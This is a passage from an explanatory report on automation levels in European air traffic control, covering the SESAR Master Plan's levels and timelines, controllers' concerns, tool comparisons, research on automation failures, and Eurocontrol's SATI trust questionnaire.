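The Master Plan sets no target year for level 1 or level 3. This hardly matters for level 1, because a centre can go straight from preparing information to recommending one solution. The missing date is a bigger problem for level 3, because a level 4 system falls back to level 3 whenever a human intervenes. Level 3 therefore has to work, and controllers have to be good at working at that level, before anyone can safely use level 4. A sensible programme would reach level 3 well before 2045.

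It is also unclear whether "ATM in Europe" operates at a level when every centre has reached it, when most have, or when the first one does. The Speed and Route Advisor at Schiphol was proposing a single best solution long before 2025, and the Maastricht centre is already preparing to let a machine handle routine flights. A European target of level 0 for 2030 doesn't prevent a single provider from going further, and a target of level 2 wouldn't show that the level suits a small approach unit with light traffic.

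### Whether the dates or the definitions moved

Both did. The end date slipped from 2040 to 2045, which continued a pattern. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan*, its overview of the editions, the EU Council endorsed the first plan in March 2009. The later editions set these horizons:

| Edition | Horizon | What was due by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2030 | Full deployment of the new SESAR concept |
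| 2015 | 2035 | A refined vision |
| 2020 | 2040 | Phase D, a fully scalable system |
| 2025 | 2045 | The Digital European Sky, with level 4 in certain phases of flight |

Since 2012, each edition of the plan has set its end date roughly twenty years ahead. The content also changed with each edition, with drones, for instance, becoming far more important, so it would be unfair to count the later dates as one deadline missed three times. Still, a provider should not treat 2045 as firmer than the earlier end dates. In *Europe Bets On Automation To Improve Air Traffic Capacity And Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, Dubois also described the new edition as a twenty-year plan for gradual automation.

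The change in definitions matters more to someone designing a tool. The scale no longer includes level 5, which described a system without a human operator. Level 4 used to mean that the machine could start actions for most tasks. Now it means that the machine takes all decisions and actions, but only within a predefined scope. A tool that resolves every conflict among a few routine overflights might have been hard to place on the 2020 scale, because it would have covered only a small share of the work, but it fits the 2025 definition of level 4 well.

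Level 2 changed too, becoming slightly more permissive about timing. The 2020 edition required a human to start every action, while the 2025 edition lets the machine choose when to carry out a solution the human has approved. The human keeps full authority over the choice of solution in both editions.

### Progress since the launch

SESAR Joint Undertaking (2025) presented the new edition at Brussels Airport on 18 February 2025, and early in 2026 the controllers' representative in SESAR still called it the latest. Progress reports since then cover deployment and money. The EU has made some SESAR functions compulsory through Common Project One, the successor to the Pilot Common Project. La Piscopia (2026), in *Keeping European skies competitive*, reported that 343 projects had been completed under Common Project One and had unlocked an estimated €27.8 billion in benefits. She heads the SESAR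 Deployment Manager, which coordinates these projects, so she is not a neutral judge of them.

CANSO's *Europe's aviation sector calls for EU to continue investment* (2026) has a much lower figure, €7.5 billion in cumulative benefits by 2025. CANSO, the trade association of service providers, issued the statement with the airlines' and airports' associations to ask governments to keep co-funding SESAR. The figures may differ because La Piscopia counts benefits that completed projects will bring in later years. The 2045 target depends on research funding that governments have to renew.

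Neither figure measures how far automation has risen. A completed project can be a better data network or a new arrival manager, and most such projects leave the controller's authority unchanged. The joint undertaking has adopted a new framework for monitoring the plan. The useful statistic for the automation targets would be the number of centres where controllers actually work at each level, and the share of their traffic handled at that level.

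### The conditions for level 4

The plan has two conditions for letting a machine decide and act on its own. First, the machine may handle only the tasks and situations within a predefined scope. Second, SESAR wants automation developed until it can handle situations, including all decisions and actions, "as well as or better than when the human is involved".

Both conditions are reasonable. They are also far too general for anyone to test a tool against them.

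The Master Plan gives no example of a scope for automation and does not assign responsibility for defining one. Under the plan, automation is meant to manage both normal and abnormal situations in certain phases of flight, but the system has to call for a human when a situation gets too complex. Some abnormal events therefore fall inside the scope and others outside, and a provider would have to sort them one by one. Such events include a pilot who does not answer a data link message, a thunderstorm across the planned route, and a passenger who falls ill and needs a diversion. Each would need either a tested response by the machine or a procedure for handing the flight back to a controller.

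In the plan's list of roles, the system also has to identify when it is "at risk" of leaving its scope and suggest moving to level 3 or lower. This works for conditions the designers thought to measure, such as the number of aircraft or the wind, but less well when the fault that takes the system out of its scope also corrupts the data it needs to detect this. The plan also calls for performance metrics that give early warning of degradation, which should help with slow deterioration but probably not with a sudden failure.

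It is also unclear how much traffic returns to the controller after an intervention. Suppose the system is handling twenty overflights on its own and the controller turns one of them by ten degrees. The plan has the system revert to level 3, but this could apply to the one flight or to all twenty. If it applies to all twenty, a small correction would suddenly give the controller twenty aircraft to supervise, and controllers would soon learn not to make small corrections. There is separate evidence on how well people take back traffic they have not been following.

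In the performance condition, "when the human is involved" could refer to several baselines, such as today's controller at level 0 or a controller in 2044 supervising a good level 3 system. The second is a much harder standard, and arguably the right one, because the provider would otherwise keep using level 3. If people and machines together outperform either alone, as SESAR's hopes for "human–machine teaming" suggest, a machine on its own could easily outperform today's controllers and still do worse than a controller with a level 3 system.

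The choice of what to compare also matters. The plan's performance areas include safety, capacity, environment and cost-efficiency. A machine might save fuel on every flight but cope worse with one rare emergency, and an average would favour it. Losses of separation are so uncommon that a trial of a few months would provide little evidence about them. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, and someone would have to judge whether the simulated emergencies were the right ones.

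The Master Plan does not specify who makes that judgement. In its description of 2045, EASA rules and guidance for approving AI applications are already in place, and controller licensing and system certification are expected to "evolve". For now, the provider and its competent authority make the judgement, as with any other change. The governing board's endorsement of the plan is not an approval of any tool. A date in the plan is therefore a reason to start preparing a safety case, but it cannot replace any part of one.

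### The controllers' objection

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) sees a more basic gap in the plan. Early in 2026, Baumgartner, the federation's coordinator for SESAR, wrote in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that the industry has never decided what the controller's role should be. He found that the role "remains ambiguous" across the Master Plan from 2012 to 2025. In some concepts the controller disappears, in others they become a kind of system manager with oversight duties, and in others they are an essential part of a team with the machine.

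He points out that controllers deal with changes nearly every week, and rejects the common belief that they oppose all change. He attributes their scepticism to decades of promises about new tools that seldom delivered. He partly blames the fragmentation of the tools, which has prevented common standards across the industry. He also doubts that designers always ask what a system is for before they build it, and suspects the success of large language models elsewhere has encouraged people to expect solutions to problems they have not defined.

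IFATCA's other recent papers take a similar position. IFATCA (2025) drafted a policy statement for its representatives that accepts AI and machine learning in air traffic management on the basis that human operators keep the central role. A working paper for IFATCA's annual conference, *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), discusses concerns about the conditions under which professionals and machines will work together ("ATCO" means air traffic controller).

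The plan's four roles are more specific than Baumgartner's summary suggests, and up to level 3 they make it fairly clear to a controller who decides what. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Key transformation levers* promises a gradual evolution of roles and skills, and a system that will "empower humans to act flexibly especially in non-nominal situations". The joint undertaking also commits to involving the workforce in design from the early stages, testing systems with their users, and making AI interpretable to operators.

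In the Master Plan's vision for 2045, people perform only the tasks that are too complex for automation. Controllers would then be expected to act flexibly in the hardest situations after long periods without routine traffic to practise on. The plan calls for training schemes that let controllers gain and retain the necessary skills, but does not explain how. Under the plan, licences would also depend on competence with the system instead of knowledge of particular sectors, so that a controller could work a wider area, which is a large change to the profession. Someone who starts training at 22 in 2026 will be 41 in 2045, and on the plan's timetable will have held most of the four roles by then.

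The answer is weakest on responsibility. In the plan, humans and automation "share responsibility for ensuring safety and efficiency". A machine cannot answer to an investigator or a court, so its share of the legal responsibility has to fall on the controller, the provider or the manufacturer. Baumgartner considers the failure to address liability perhaps the biggest unspoken problem in the debate. An early SESAR project, ALIAS, studied liability, and he credits EASA's 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI with a first approach to it in aviation. He worries most about "just culture", the principle that staff who report honest mistakes should not be punished for them. That principle is hard to apply to a safeguarder at level 4 until someone has established whether they were supposed to be watching.

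## Deciding how far to automate a task

The Master Plan sets targets for all of Europe, but a service provider has to choose an automation level for one tool in its own airspace. The SESAR project behind LOAT compared different versions of the same kind of tool and found that the highest level the software can reach is often the wrong choice. Two of its comparisons show how much the right level depends on traffic and terrain.

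### Conflict alerts where aircraft climb and descend

Medium-term conflict detection can raise alerts automatically or check a clearance only on request. Save's *Not all or nothing, not all the same* compares the two versions. Both belong in column B of LOAT, with the automatic version at the higher level.

According to trial reports that the project analysed, automatic alerts supported controllers better in fairly simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, the on-request version was the better compromise. The tools could not predict those flight paths accurately, and the automatic version raised so many nuisance alerts that it became less useful.

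Climbing aircraft are hard to predict because their rate of climb depends on their weight, the weather and how the crew flies. If a tool can predict only that an aircraft will climb at between 1,500 and 2,500 feet per minute, then after six minutes the aircraft could be anywhere in a band 6,000 feet deep, six times the usual vertical separation minimum. An automatic tool has to warn about much of that band or risk missing a real conflict. A sector with twenty aircraft has 190 pairs to check, so false alarms for 2% of them would mean about four unnecessary alerts. If the controller instead asks about one aircraft, the tool checks only nineteen pairs, and the controller is already thinking about that flight.

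The German service provider DFS developed both versions in the Controller Assistance Tools (CATO) project. It wanted to use tools designed for upper airspace in the lower airspace controlled from Munich and Bremen, where far more aircraft are climbing or descending. Save and colleagues report that DFS had to adapt the algorithms and settings because procedures, traffic, sector layout and routes differed so much. They rate the automatic search B5 and the on-request check B3.

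The CATO check tests fifty flight levels at ten rates of climb or descent for each aircraft, about 500 combinations in all. It then colours the levels in the controller's menu green if they are free of conflicts, orange if they are not, and blue if they are free only when the aircraft keeps to a certain rate. The blue levels deal well with the prediction problem, because the controller can remove much of the uncertainty by telling the pilot what rate to fly.

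The on-request version finds a conflict only if the controller thinks to ask. Save does not report how many conflicts controllers missed this way, the alert rates, or the names of the centres. His comparison is good evidence that the best level can change with the traffic, but it does not show at what point a provider should switch. A provider could also use different levels in different sectors, or offer both versions, as CATO does, and adjust the automatic alerts until they are tolerable. DFS took this last approach, using repeated prototypes and feedback from controllers, but had tried the tools only in simulations with 30 to 40 aircraft per hour in each sector.

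### Arrival advice in minutes or in exact speeds

The other comparison is between two versions of an arrival manager. The first put a short code on each aircraft's label, such as "G" for a flight that should gain two minutes or more and "LL" for one that should lose six or more. The second gave an exact ground speed and a time to start the descent.

In principle, the exact version produced a more orderly and stable landing sequence, provided controllers followed it strictly. Where Save's sources tested it, controllers often couldn't do so because the terrain and route layout restricted what they could do with each flight, and continuous descents, the most efficient kind, were not always possible.

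The controllers preferred the codes. With the codes, they could delay a flight by a few minutes by slowing it down and keeping it at its level until the normal point of descent, or by starting the descent early and bringing it down in steps. They could do the same with the exact version, but once they departed from the recommended speed or time, the tool was of no further use to them.

Both versions could be rated C2 under LOAT's definitions, because the controller may choose another solution with either. They differ in how much of the solution the tool works out, which the rating does not capture. A provider comparing two designs should also note whether each recommends a goal, such as losing six minutes, or a specific way to reach it. Recommending a goal suits places where controllers know about restrictions that are missing from the software.

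Save concludes from this case that a lower level of automation may be better than none. If the provider had offered only the exact version, controllers would probably have ignored it and lost the benefit. However, he reports what controllers preferred but not how much fuel or delay each version saved, so the case is better evidence of usability than of efficiency.

### How SESAR assesses a level

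Project 16.05.01 turned cases like these into guidance for human factors specialists. Save and colleagues explain that the guidelines set out a process for finding the right criteria for designing and testing a tool, but "will not prescribe specific solutions". The aim is to determine the operational context in which a level of automation is feasible and fit for purpose. If a specialist finds that a level fits, the provider and its regulator then decide whether to permit its use.

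According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the guidance supports finding the human performance problems a tool may cause, choosing the tool's automation level with LOAT, and applying design principles that the project linked to particular levels. The project compiled its list of problems from SESAR's plans, research inside and outside aviation, and interviews with operational and human factors experts. The list includes loss of skill, extra workload, excessive trust, and a poor balance between early warnings and false alarms.

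In the CATO check, for example, DFS expected the tool to reduce mental workload by showing controllers which flight levels were free of conflicts, and to preserve their skills because they would still choose the solution. But controllers might trust the suggestions too much, and they would have to enter every clearance into the system because the tool calculates future conflicts from those entries. Before buying the tool, a provider would want to know how this added work compares with the work saved, which its automation level alone would not show.

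A separate SESAR project developed the procedure for assessing human performance as a whole. Eurocontrol already had a five-stage method, which EUROCONTROL's *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (2011) describes. The new one added a requirement to prove specific claims. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2014) calls these claims "arguments" and groups them into four areas:

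- the roles of the people involved;
- how each person works with the system;
- teams and communication;
- the transition to the new way of working, including acceptability, training, skills and staffing.

Specialists start by working out what the new concept is and how it would affect people. Then they test and improve it, and finally they collect the findings and conclude whether it should move to the next phase of development. They repeat these steps in each of three phases, and the claims and the evidence become more detailed each time:

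| Phase | Purpose | Evidence that might suit the arrival manager above |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Scope | Interviews about how controllers delay flights now, and which local restrictions apply |
| V2 | Feasibility | Simple simulations of both versions, to see whether controllers can follow the advice |
| V3 | Pre-industrial development and integration | Realistic simulations with a working prototype, full traffic and both controllers of each sector |

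The phases and their purposes are SESAR's, but the evidence in the last column is only an illustration. A project can stall on human performance grounds at the conclusion that ends each phase. If controllers can use the exact speeds only by neglecting other traffic, the specialists cannot prove one of their claims, and the developers have to change the design, lower the level of automation or give up. Any of these is much easier in V1 than in V3, when the software exists and people have become attached to it.

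SESAR's process ends before industrial production and deployment, so a tool that passes all three phases still needs approval. The process also depends on specialists who know how to use it. In 2014, the SESAR Joint Undertaking admitted that there were too few of them, that many project managers did not know what the process involved, and that users had trouble finding their way around the guidance. The process was still in use nine years later, when SESAR Joint Undertaking (2023) published an assessment of attention guidance that included a plan, results, newly identified problems and recommendations.

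### What happens when the tool fails

Neither comparison covers automation failures. A tool that takes over more of the work may leave controllers less able to do that work when the tool fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined this possibility in a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments from several fields, including air traffic control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

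Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. A higher level within one function counted as more automation, and so did automating a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They also ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a number that shows how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The averages were as follows:

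| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the tool works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while the tool works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but make people worse at taking over after a breakdown. Workload tended to fall, although two experiments found a strong increase. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, also tended to fall.

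The losses after a breakdown were largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is the step from column B to column C in LOAT. For the six experiments that spanned this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation partly by choosing actions themselves. They reject the common advice that a medium level is best, because each increase in automation seems to add some risk. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

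These results are weaker than the table may suggest. Tau measures how consistently more automation helped or hurt, but not by how much. The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the direction the researchers expected. With ordinary two-tailed tests, only the benefit for routine work would meet the usual 5% threshold. At most three of the six experiments behind the −0.90 figure measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues also counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of poor situation awareness, so that measure partly overlaps with performance.

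### Do the results apply to experienced controllers?

Most of the participants were students. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that this affected the result, but Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the findings do not carry over to complex work. They selected the four experiments with non-student participants and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full simulator.

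The five results do not form a pattern. More automation helped airline pilots with routine work and hurt military personnel working outside their own field. It made no significant difference in a second military experiment. In the experiment with en-route controllers, the closest to this subject, tau was zero on all six measures, including both measures of performance after a breakdown. The nuclear operators performed no better or worse with more automation, but their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what one would expect from the meta-analysis.

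This is a fair warning against applying a result from students to a control room, but it does not show that experienced controllers are unaffected. Of these five experiments, only the one with controllers has a result for performance after a breakdown. A tau of zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. A provider therefore has good reason to suspect a tool that chooses actions will make failures harder to handle, but it does not know how much harder for its own controllers.

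### The dispute over levels

The disagreement over how to divide work between people and machines goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better. Designers were supposed to use such lists to give each function to the better "player", according to a position paper by EUROCONTROL (2019). Levels of automation were another approach to the same problem. Others proposed broad metaphors for how people and machines should work together, but according to the position paper these were never used in real systems.

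Dekker and Woods challenged the idea of dividing up tasks in 2002. Save cites and accepts their argument that automation changes how people work as well as passing existing tasks to a machine. The CATO check, for example, requires typing every clearance so that the tool can calculate conflicts, a new task that nobody could have identified by dividing up the old job.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that levels can guide design at all. They were replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, who admits that predictions based on levels have been unreliable but wants to improve the models. By their account, Kaber argues that levels are convenient, that human factors research offers designers nothing better, and that more detailed models tested in realistic settings should predict performance more accurately. He also points out that the car industry has adopted a scale of levels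 for automated driving.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a handy model is of little use if its predictions are poor, and that the lack of a replacement does not justify keeping it. More detailed models would need enormous amounts of data on human performance, a need that researchers have recognised since the 1950s but never met. Jamieson and Skraaning also suspect that the basic concepts are wrong, so adding detail would not help. They instead favour building prototypes, testing them in complex working environments and deriving design principles from the results.

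They also cite practitioners who tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines had written policies that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. After some experience, they let pilots choose whatever combination of functions suited the situation, because the functions did not fit a single hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

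The airlines' experience is strongest as evidence against using a single scale for a whole cockpit. LOAT avoids much of that problem by rating each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this defence and warn that adding more scales, or letting levels change with circumstances, could produce a separate description for every situation and no general predictions. Even so, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe growing interest in adaptive automation for air traffic control, which adjusts the machine's help as demand changes while trying to keep controllers engaged and in charge.

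A separate description for every situation is not a serious problem for a service provider, which needs to know how one tool will work in one centre. LOAT can describe the options precisely. "On-request check, B3" and "automatic search, B5" are clear alternatives that a provider can build and test with its own traffic, but it cannot look up the better one in a table. Both comparisons from project 16.05.01 came from testing, and a designer who knew only the levels could not have predicted either result.

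The meta-analysis is still useful for deciding where to test hardest. If a tool only analyses information, trials should concentrate on false alarms and missed conflicts. If it recommends or chooses actions, trials should also include sudden failures, with controllers who have used the tool long enough to depend on it. Jamieson and Skraaning could accept that advice because it calls for realistic trials without assuming their outcome.

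### Recording the choice and noticing a bad one

The UK has tried to make this decision more systematic. In February 2014, a workshop of the Civil Aviation Authority and industry concluded that advanced automation needed no additional regulation, but that regulators and industry needed guidance. Aldridge, who was the human factors lead for automation at NATS, the UK service provider, presented the resulting advice in *The Practicalities of Advanced Controller Assistance Tools* (2015). She advises identifying the real need for automation first, then documenting the decision on its level, including how it balances business needs, reliability and the abilities people will retain. She also recommends relying as little as possible on people as monitors.

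A written record of the decision is useful mainly because people forget why they chose a level of automation. For the arrival manager, the record might say that controllers need freedom over the descent because of terrain. If a new route later removed that constraint, the provider would know that the version with exact speeds was worth testing again. Without the record, the provider might keep the codes out of habit, or replace them with exact speeds during a software upgrade without realizing that it was making a decision about automation.

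NATS has also worked on a more formal method, the Automation Optimisation Horizon Indicator. NATS planned to develop it in workshops with experts and apply it to scenarios with low to high levels of automation, to decide "what we could automate and what we shouldn't". CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the parent project, 4DSkyways, delivered a framework for assessing how automation affects air traffic control tasks. NATS's public description gives the method's aim but no criteria or results, so it offers other providers little practical help in choosing a level of automation.

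Once the tool is in service, there are usually signs if the automation level is wrong. The easiest to measure is the share of alerts that lead to no action. A high share suggests that the automatic search is too sensitive or that flight paths are too hard to predict, in which case the on-request version may be better. But some of these alerts may have a simpler cause. In CATO, an alert disappears only after the controller has entered the clearance that solves the conflict, so a controller who gives the clearance by radio and enters it late will keep seeing the alert in the meantime.

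Another sign is that controllers regularly ignore a tool's advice, such as the speeds an arrival manager recommends. A provider should find out why before blaming them or ordering them to comply. They may know about a restriction the tool does not take into account, in which case less specific advice would help. They may also distrust a tool that is right, in which case lowering its automation level would waste it. Experiments on acceptance can help distinguish these cases.

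Workarounds are harder to see in the data, so someone has to sit next to controllers and watch for them. Controllers may enter a clearance they don't intend to give just to remove an alert, or keep private notes because the screen hides something they need. Aldridge recommends monitoring how people use the system in service and regularly checking the assumptions behind its design.

An automation level can also be too high without any of these signs. If a tool is reliable and gives good advice, controllers will use it and be happy with it, but their ability to work without it may decline. Complaints and usage figures will not reveal this, so a provider has to practise failures. Aldridge advises providers to identify and maintain the skills controllers would need in a failure. She also wants every deployment to have a plan to return to the previous system. Such a plan is only realistic while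 controllers can still work the old way, so the provider should schedule a review of the level to take place before those skills fade.

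## Measuring trust with Eurocontrol's SHAPE questionnaire

When controllers ignore a tool, the provider has to find out whether they distrust it and, if so, whether the distrust is justified. Eurocontrol developed a questionnaire for this in SHAPE (Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM), a project it started in 2000. Airlines had already learned that cockpit automation designed without enough thought for its users could lead to what Eurocontrol called "automation-assisted accidents", and Eurocontrol wanted to prevent similar problems in control centres.

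SKYbrary's *SHAPE*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, lists the seven issues that the project identified:

- Trust: do controllers rely on the tool neither too little nor too much?
- Situation awareness: do they still know what the traffic is doing?
- Teamwork: how does the tool change who does what, and how colleagues share information?
- Skills: which new skills do controllers need, and which old ones may fade?
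- Recovery from failure: can controllers diagnose a fault and limit its effects?
- Workload: does the tool create new mental demands while taking over other tasks?
- Ageing: does the tool suit controllers of every age?

The SHAPE project produced questionnaires on trust, situation awareness, teamwork and workload, and Eurocontrol also built a computerised toolkit for predicting the mental demands of new systems. Trust was the first topic, and in May 2003 Eurocontrol published three reports on it, all titled *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) reviewed the literature, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) developed the questionnaire, and Kelly (2003) drew up principles for introducing new tools.

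### What trust means and what it depends on

Goillau and his co-authors define trust as the extent to which a user is willing to act on a tool's information, recommendations, actions and decisions. They added "information" to the literature review's definition to cover tools such as short-term conflict alert, which warn controllers without advising them.

Trust in this sense is a state of mind, so a provider cannot infer it from behaviour alone. Kelly and colleagues point out that a controller may trust a tool but leave it switched off because they expect to do better by hand. Another may keep a tool open on the screen and ignore it.

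The review lists twelve things that trust depends on. Nine are properties of the tool: its reliability, robustness, competence, dependability, predictability, usefulness and reputation, how easy it is to understand, and whether it makes its intended actions clear. The other three are the user's familiarity with the tool, their faith that it will cope with new situations, and their confidence in their own ability. Understanding a tool means seeing why it makes a recommendation, for example why it recommends a climb rather than a turn for one of two converging aircraft.

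Most of the evidence came from simulated industrial plants. In experiments by Lee and Moray, an equation based on trust and self-confidence predicted when operators would take over from the automation, in some cases explaining over 80% of the variation. During a session, only the latest one or two experiences affected trust. Muir and Moray found that distrust of a pump's faulty display spread to the same pump's working control system, but not to similar, independent systems. If air traffic controllers react the same way, one faulty function could make them distrust the rest of a product.

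The kind of error also affects trust. In a small air traffic simulation that the review describes, a missed conflict lowered trust more than a false alarm did. Controllers told Goillau and colleagues that they could forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict, but that a single missed head-on conflict would destroy their trust.

### Why more trust is not always better

The SHAPE researchers wanted controllers to trust a tool as much as its reliability justified. Overtrust means relying on a tool more than its reliability justifies. Distrust means being unwilling to act on what a tool offers, which is a problem only if the tool is reliable. Distrusting an unreliable tool is correct, so training that leaves controllers doing so has worked.

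Unjustified distrust can cancel the benefit of a tool. In a trial under PHARE, an earlier Eurocontrol research programme, planning controllers used a new tool to plan climbs that sometimes took one aircraft safely in front of another. The controllers handling the aircraft did not trust these plans and watched them closely, which may have added to their workload. The trial did not show the expected gain in capacity, and its evaluators gave mistrust as one of the reasons.

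Managers may also expect more distrust than there is. In a survey by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, over 60% of controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new air traffic control technology. Managers tended to assume that controllers would distrust it and be unable to learn it.

Complacency is over-reliance that makes people miss a tool's faults. The psychologist Neville Moray disputed the usual evidence for it, that operators of reliable systems missed some faults. He argued that it is rational to check a reliable system less often, and that even someone who checks at the best rate will miss some faults. On his account, people are complacent only if they check less often than that. A provider would therefore need to record how often controllers check a tool, for instance with eye tracking, as well as how many faults they catch. Moray's analysis also implies that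 a good alarm for the tool's own failures would help more than telling controllers to be vigilant.

### What the questionnaire asks

Eurocontrol designed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI) mainly for real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic at normal speed. The last version that Goillau and his co-authors tested, 0.2a, has one part for the start of the day and one for the end.

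In the morning, controllers mark their overall trust in the whole system on a line from 0% to 100%. They also write down what would have to change for them to trust it more, and whether they would work live traffic with the tools. After the day's runs, they rate a named tool from −5 to +5 on seven factors:

| Factor | What the controller rates |
|---|---|
| Reliability | How much of the time the tool is working |
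| Accuracy | Whether the data it displays are correct |
| Understanding | Whether they understand its behaviour and intent |
| Faith | How far they would believe it in unknown situations |
| Liking | How much they like using it |
| Familiarity | How easy and natural it is to use |
| Robustness | How well it recovers from errors |

They then rank the seven factors from 1 (least important) to 7 (most important). On further scales from 0% to 100%, they rate their trust in the tool, the simulated system, their colleagues, others such as pilots, and themselves. Finally, they mark their overall trust again and explain any change since the morning.

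Goillau and his co-authors refer to average scores but give no formula for combining the seven ratings or weighting them by rank. A provider that publishes a single SATI score should therefore explain how it calculated that score.

### What the trials established

The team tried SATI in two simulations at Eurocontrol's experimental centre in Brétigny, France, in late 2000. The first had only four controllers, two Irish and two Romanian, who could complete the questionnaire but had some trouble ranking the factors. In the second, twenty Scandinavian and German controllers used SATI for two days and then filled in a supplement on what trust meant to them.

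These twenty controllers objected to the questionnaire's main idea. They said they either trusted a tool or did not, so a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them, although their confidence in a tool could vary. In the supplement, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78% agreed that they had various degrees of confidence in it. Goillau and his co-authors concluded that this directly contradicted most of the research, which treats trust as a matter of degree.

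The two views may be closer than that. The controllers said they used a tool they trusted only when they had enough confidence in it for the situation. Their yes-or-no decision to use it therefore depended on a level of confidence that can vary. Moray, who reviewed the report, similarly suggested that a quantity can change gradually and still act like a switch once it passes a threshold.

The reliability controllers say they need is a poor guide to what they accept. In the supplement, 56% said there was a minimum level of trust for using automation, and they put it at 99.95% to 100% reliability. Yet controllers did not want to give up short-term conflict alert, although they knew it produced false alarms. They may ask for near-perfect reliability because, as one participant said, a judge would want to know after an accident why controllers had relied on a tool they didn't trust. Moray recommended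 also asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month.

Two former UK controllers then went through the questionnaire item by item. They found it too complex and thought faith in the unknown had no place in air traffic control. They also wanted a question on whether the tool made the job easier. In the proposed version 0.3, controllers answer yes or no to whether they are prepared to trust the system, and then indicate how much confidence they have in it. This version drops faith and robustness, adds usefulness, and has a separate sheet for each tool. Nobody had tested it when Eurocontrol published it.

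The trials showed that controllers could complete SATI during a simulation and that it produced useful comments. Goillau and his co-authors also claim that the scores reflected how reliable the simulation and tools were, but the evidence for this is limited. The second simulation had had technical problems the week before, and the scores were low, but there was no reliable simulation to compare them with.

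The team could not show that SATI scores were related to anything controllers did, such as how much traffic they handled or how often they opened a tool's window. It recommended a large, reliable simulation to look for such a relationship. SATI also had no norms, so nobody could say whether a score was high or low for a European controller.

According to SKYbrary, Eurocontrol revised the SHAPE questionnaires in 2007 to make them easier to use, improve their measurement properties and give better guidance on analysing the data. SKYbrary's *SATI* (2022) still lists the trust index as one of the four SHAPE questionnaires. A provider should start from the revised version and check the scores against its own records, because a SKYbrary listing does not show that the questionnaire is valid.

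### Two tools with the same average

The following example is invented. A centre tries two conflict detection tools, and its controllers give them these average ratings:

| Factor | Importance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 | +4 | 0 |
| Reliability | 6 | +5 | −1 |
| Understanding | 5 | −3 | +5 |
| Robustness | 4 | +4 | +2 |
| Faith | 3 | +3 | −1 |
| Familiarity | 2 | 0 | +5 |
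| Liking | 1 | +1 | +4 |
| Plain average | | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Average weighted by importance | | +2.5 | +1.4 |

To calculate the weighted average, the centre multiplies each rating by its importance rank, adds the results and divides by 28, the sum of the ranks. Tool A scores higher, but the centre would be wrong to buy it on that basis. The centre's controllers believe that A is accurate but do not understand how it works, while they find B clear and pleasant but doubt that it is right.

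The centre should ask controllers when they would expect tool A to be wrong. It could show them ten alerts, some false, and see whether they can tell which to doubt. If they can't, they may follow A's errors, or stop using it after the first alert that puzzles them. Clearer displays or better training might help.

For tool B, the centre should ask controllers which errors they noticed and compare their answers with the simulator's records. If B missed conflicts, the controllers judged it correctly and the developers have to fix it. If B found nearly all of them, something else must have caused their doubt, perhaps a slow display or one memorable false alarm.

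The centre should also look at the spread of individual ratings. Twenty controllers who all rate a tool +2 produce the same average as ten who rate it +5 and ten who rate it −1. In the second case, the centre should find out who gave the low ratings. If they all work the sectors with the most climbing traffic, they may have seen a weakness that the others have not.

### How providers can misread a score

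A high trust score does not prove that a tool is safe, because a tool that controllers overtrust also gets a high score. The two former controllers considered a hidden fault far more dangerous than an obvious breakdown, because controllers do not know to compensate for it. Such a fault would not lower the trust score until someone discovered it. Good traffic results do not prove safety either, because, as one participant remarked, skilled controllers can get good results from an unreliable system.

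Another mistake is to measure trust after a single day in a simulator. If recent experience dominates, as Lee and Moray found, one software crash that afternoon could decide the result. Controllers may also accept a tool in simulation but refuse to rely on it with real aircraft, although Moray found no difference in how British military controllers worked in the two settings. A few days of simulation also cannot show what happens after months of routine use. A provider should repeat the questionnaire during the trials and again once the tool is in service, and should distinguish trust in the simulator from trust in the tool.

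The most basic mistake is to collect a trust score without measuring the tool's reliability. For a conflict detection tool, the provider needs to know how many real conflicts it missed and how many of its alerts were false, in the same traffic that the controllers saw. Trust and reliability are measured on different scales, so a tool that is 70% reliable should not be expected to score 70% for trust. A better test is to run versions of the tool with different known error rates and see whether trust falls as errors increase. Without reliability figures, a provider cannot tell whether a low trust score calls for more training or a better tool.

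SATI also asks for the controller's name. The former controllers doubted that many people would answer honestly about trust in their colleagues, and an employee whose manager has championed a tool may hesitate to criticise it. Someone outside the project could replace the names with codes, so the provider could still follow each person's answers over time.

### The scale that NASA adapted

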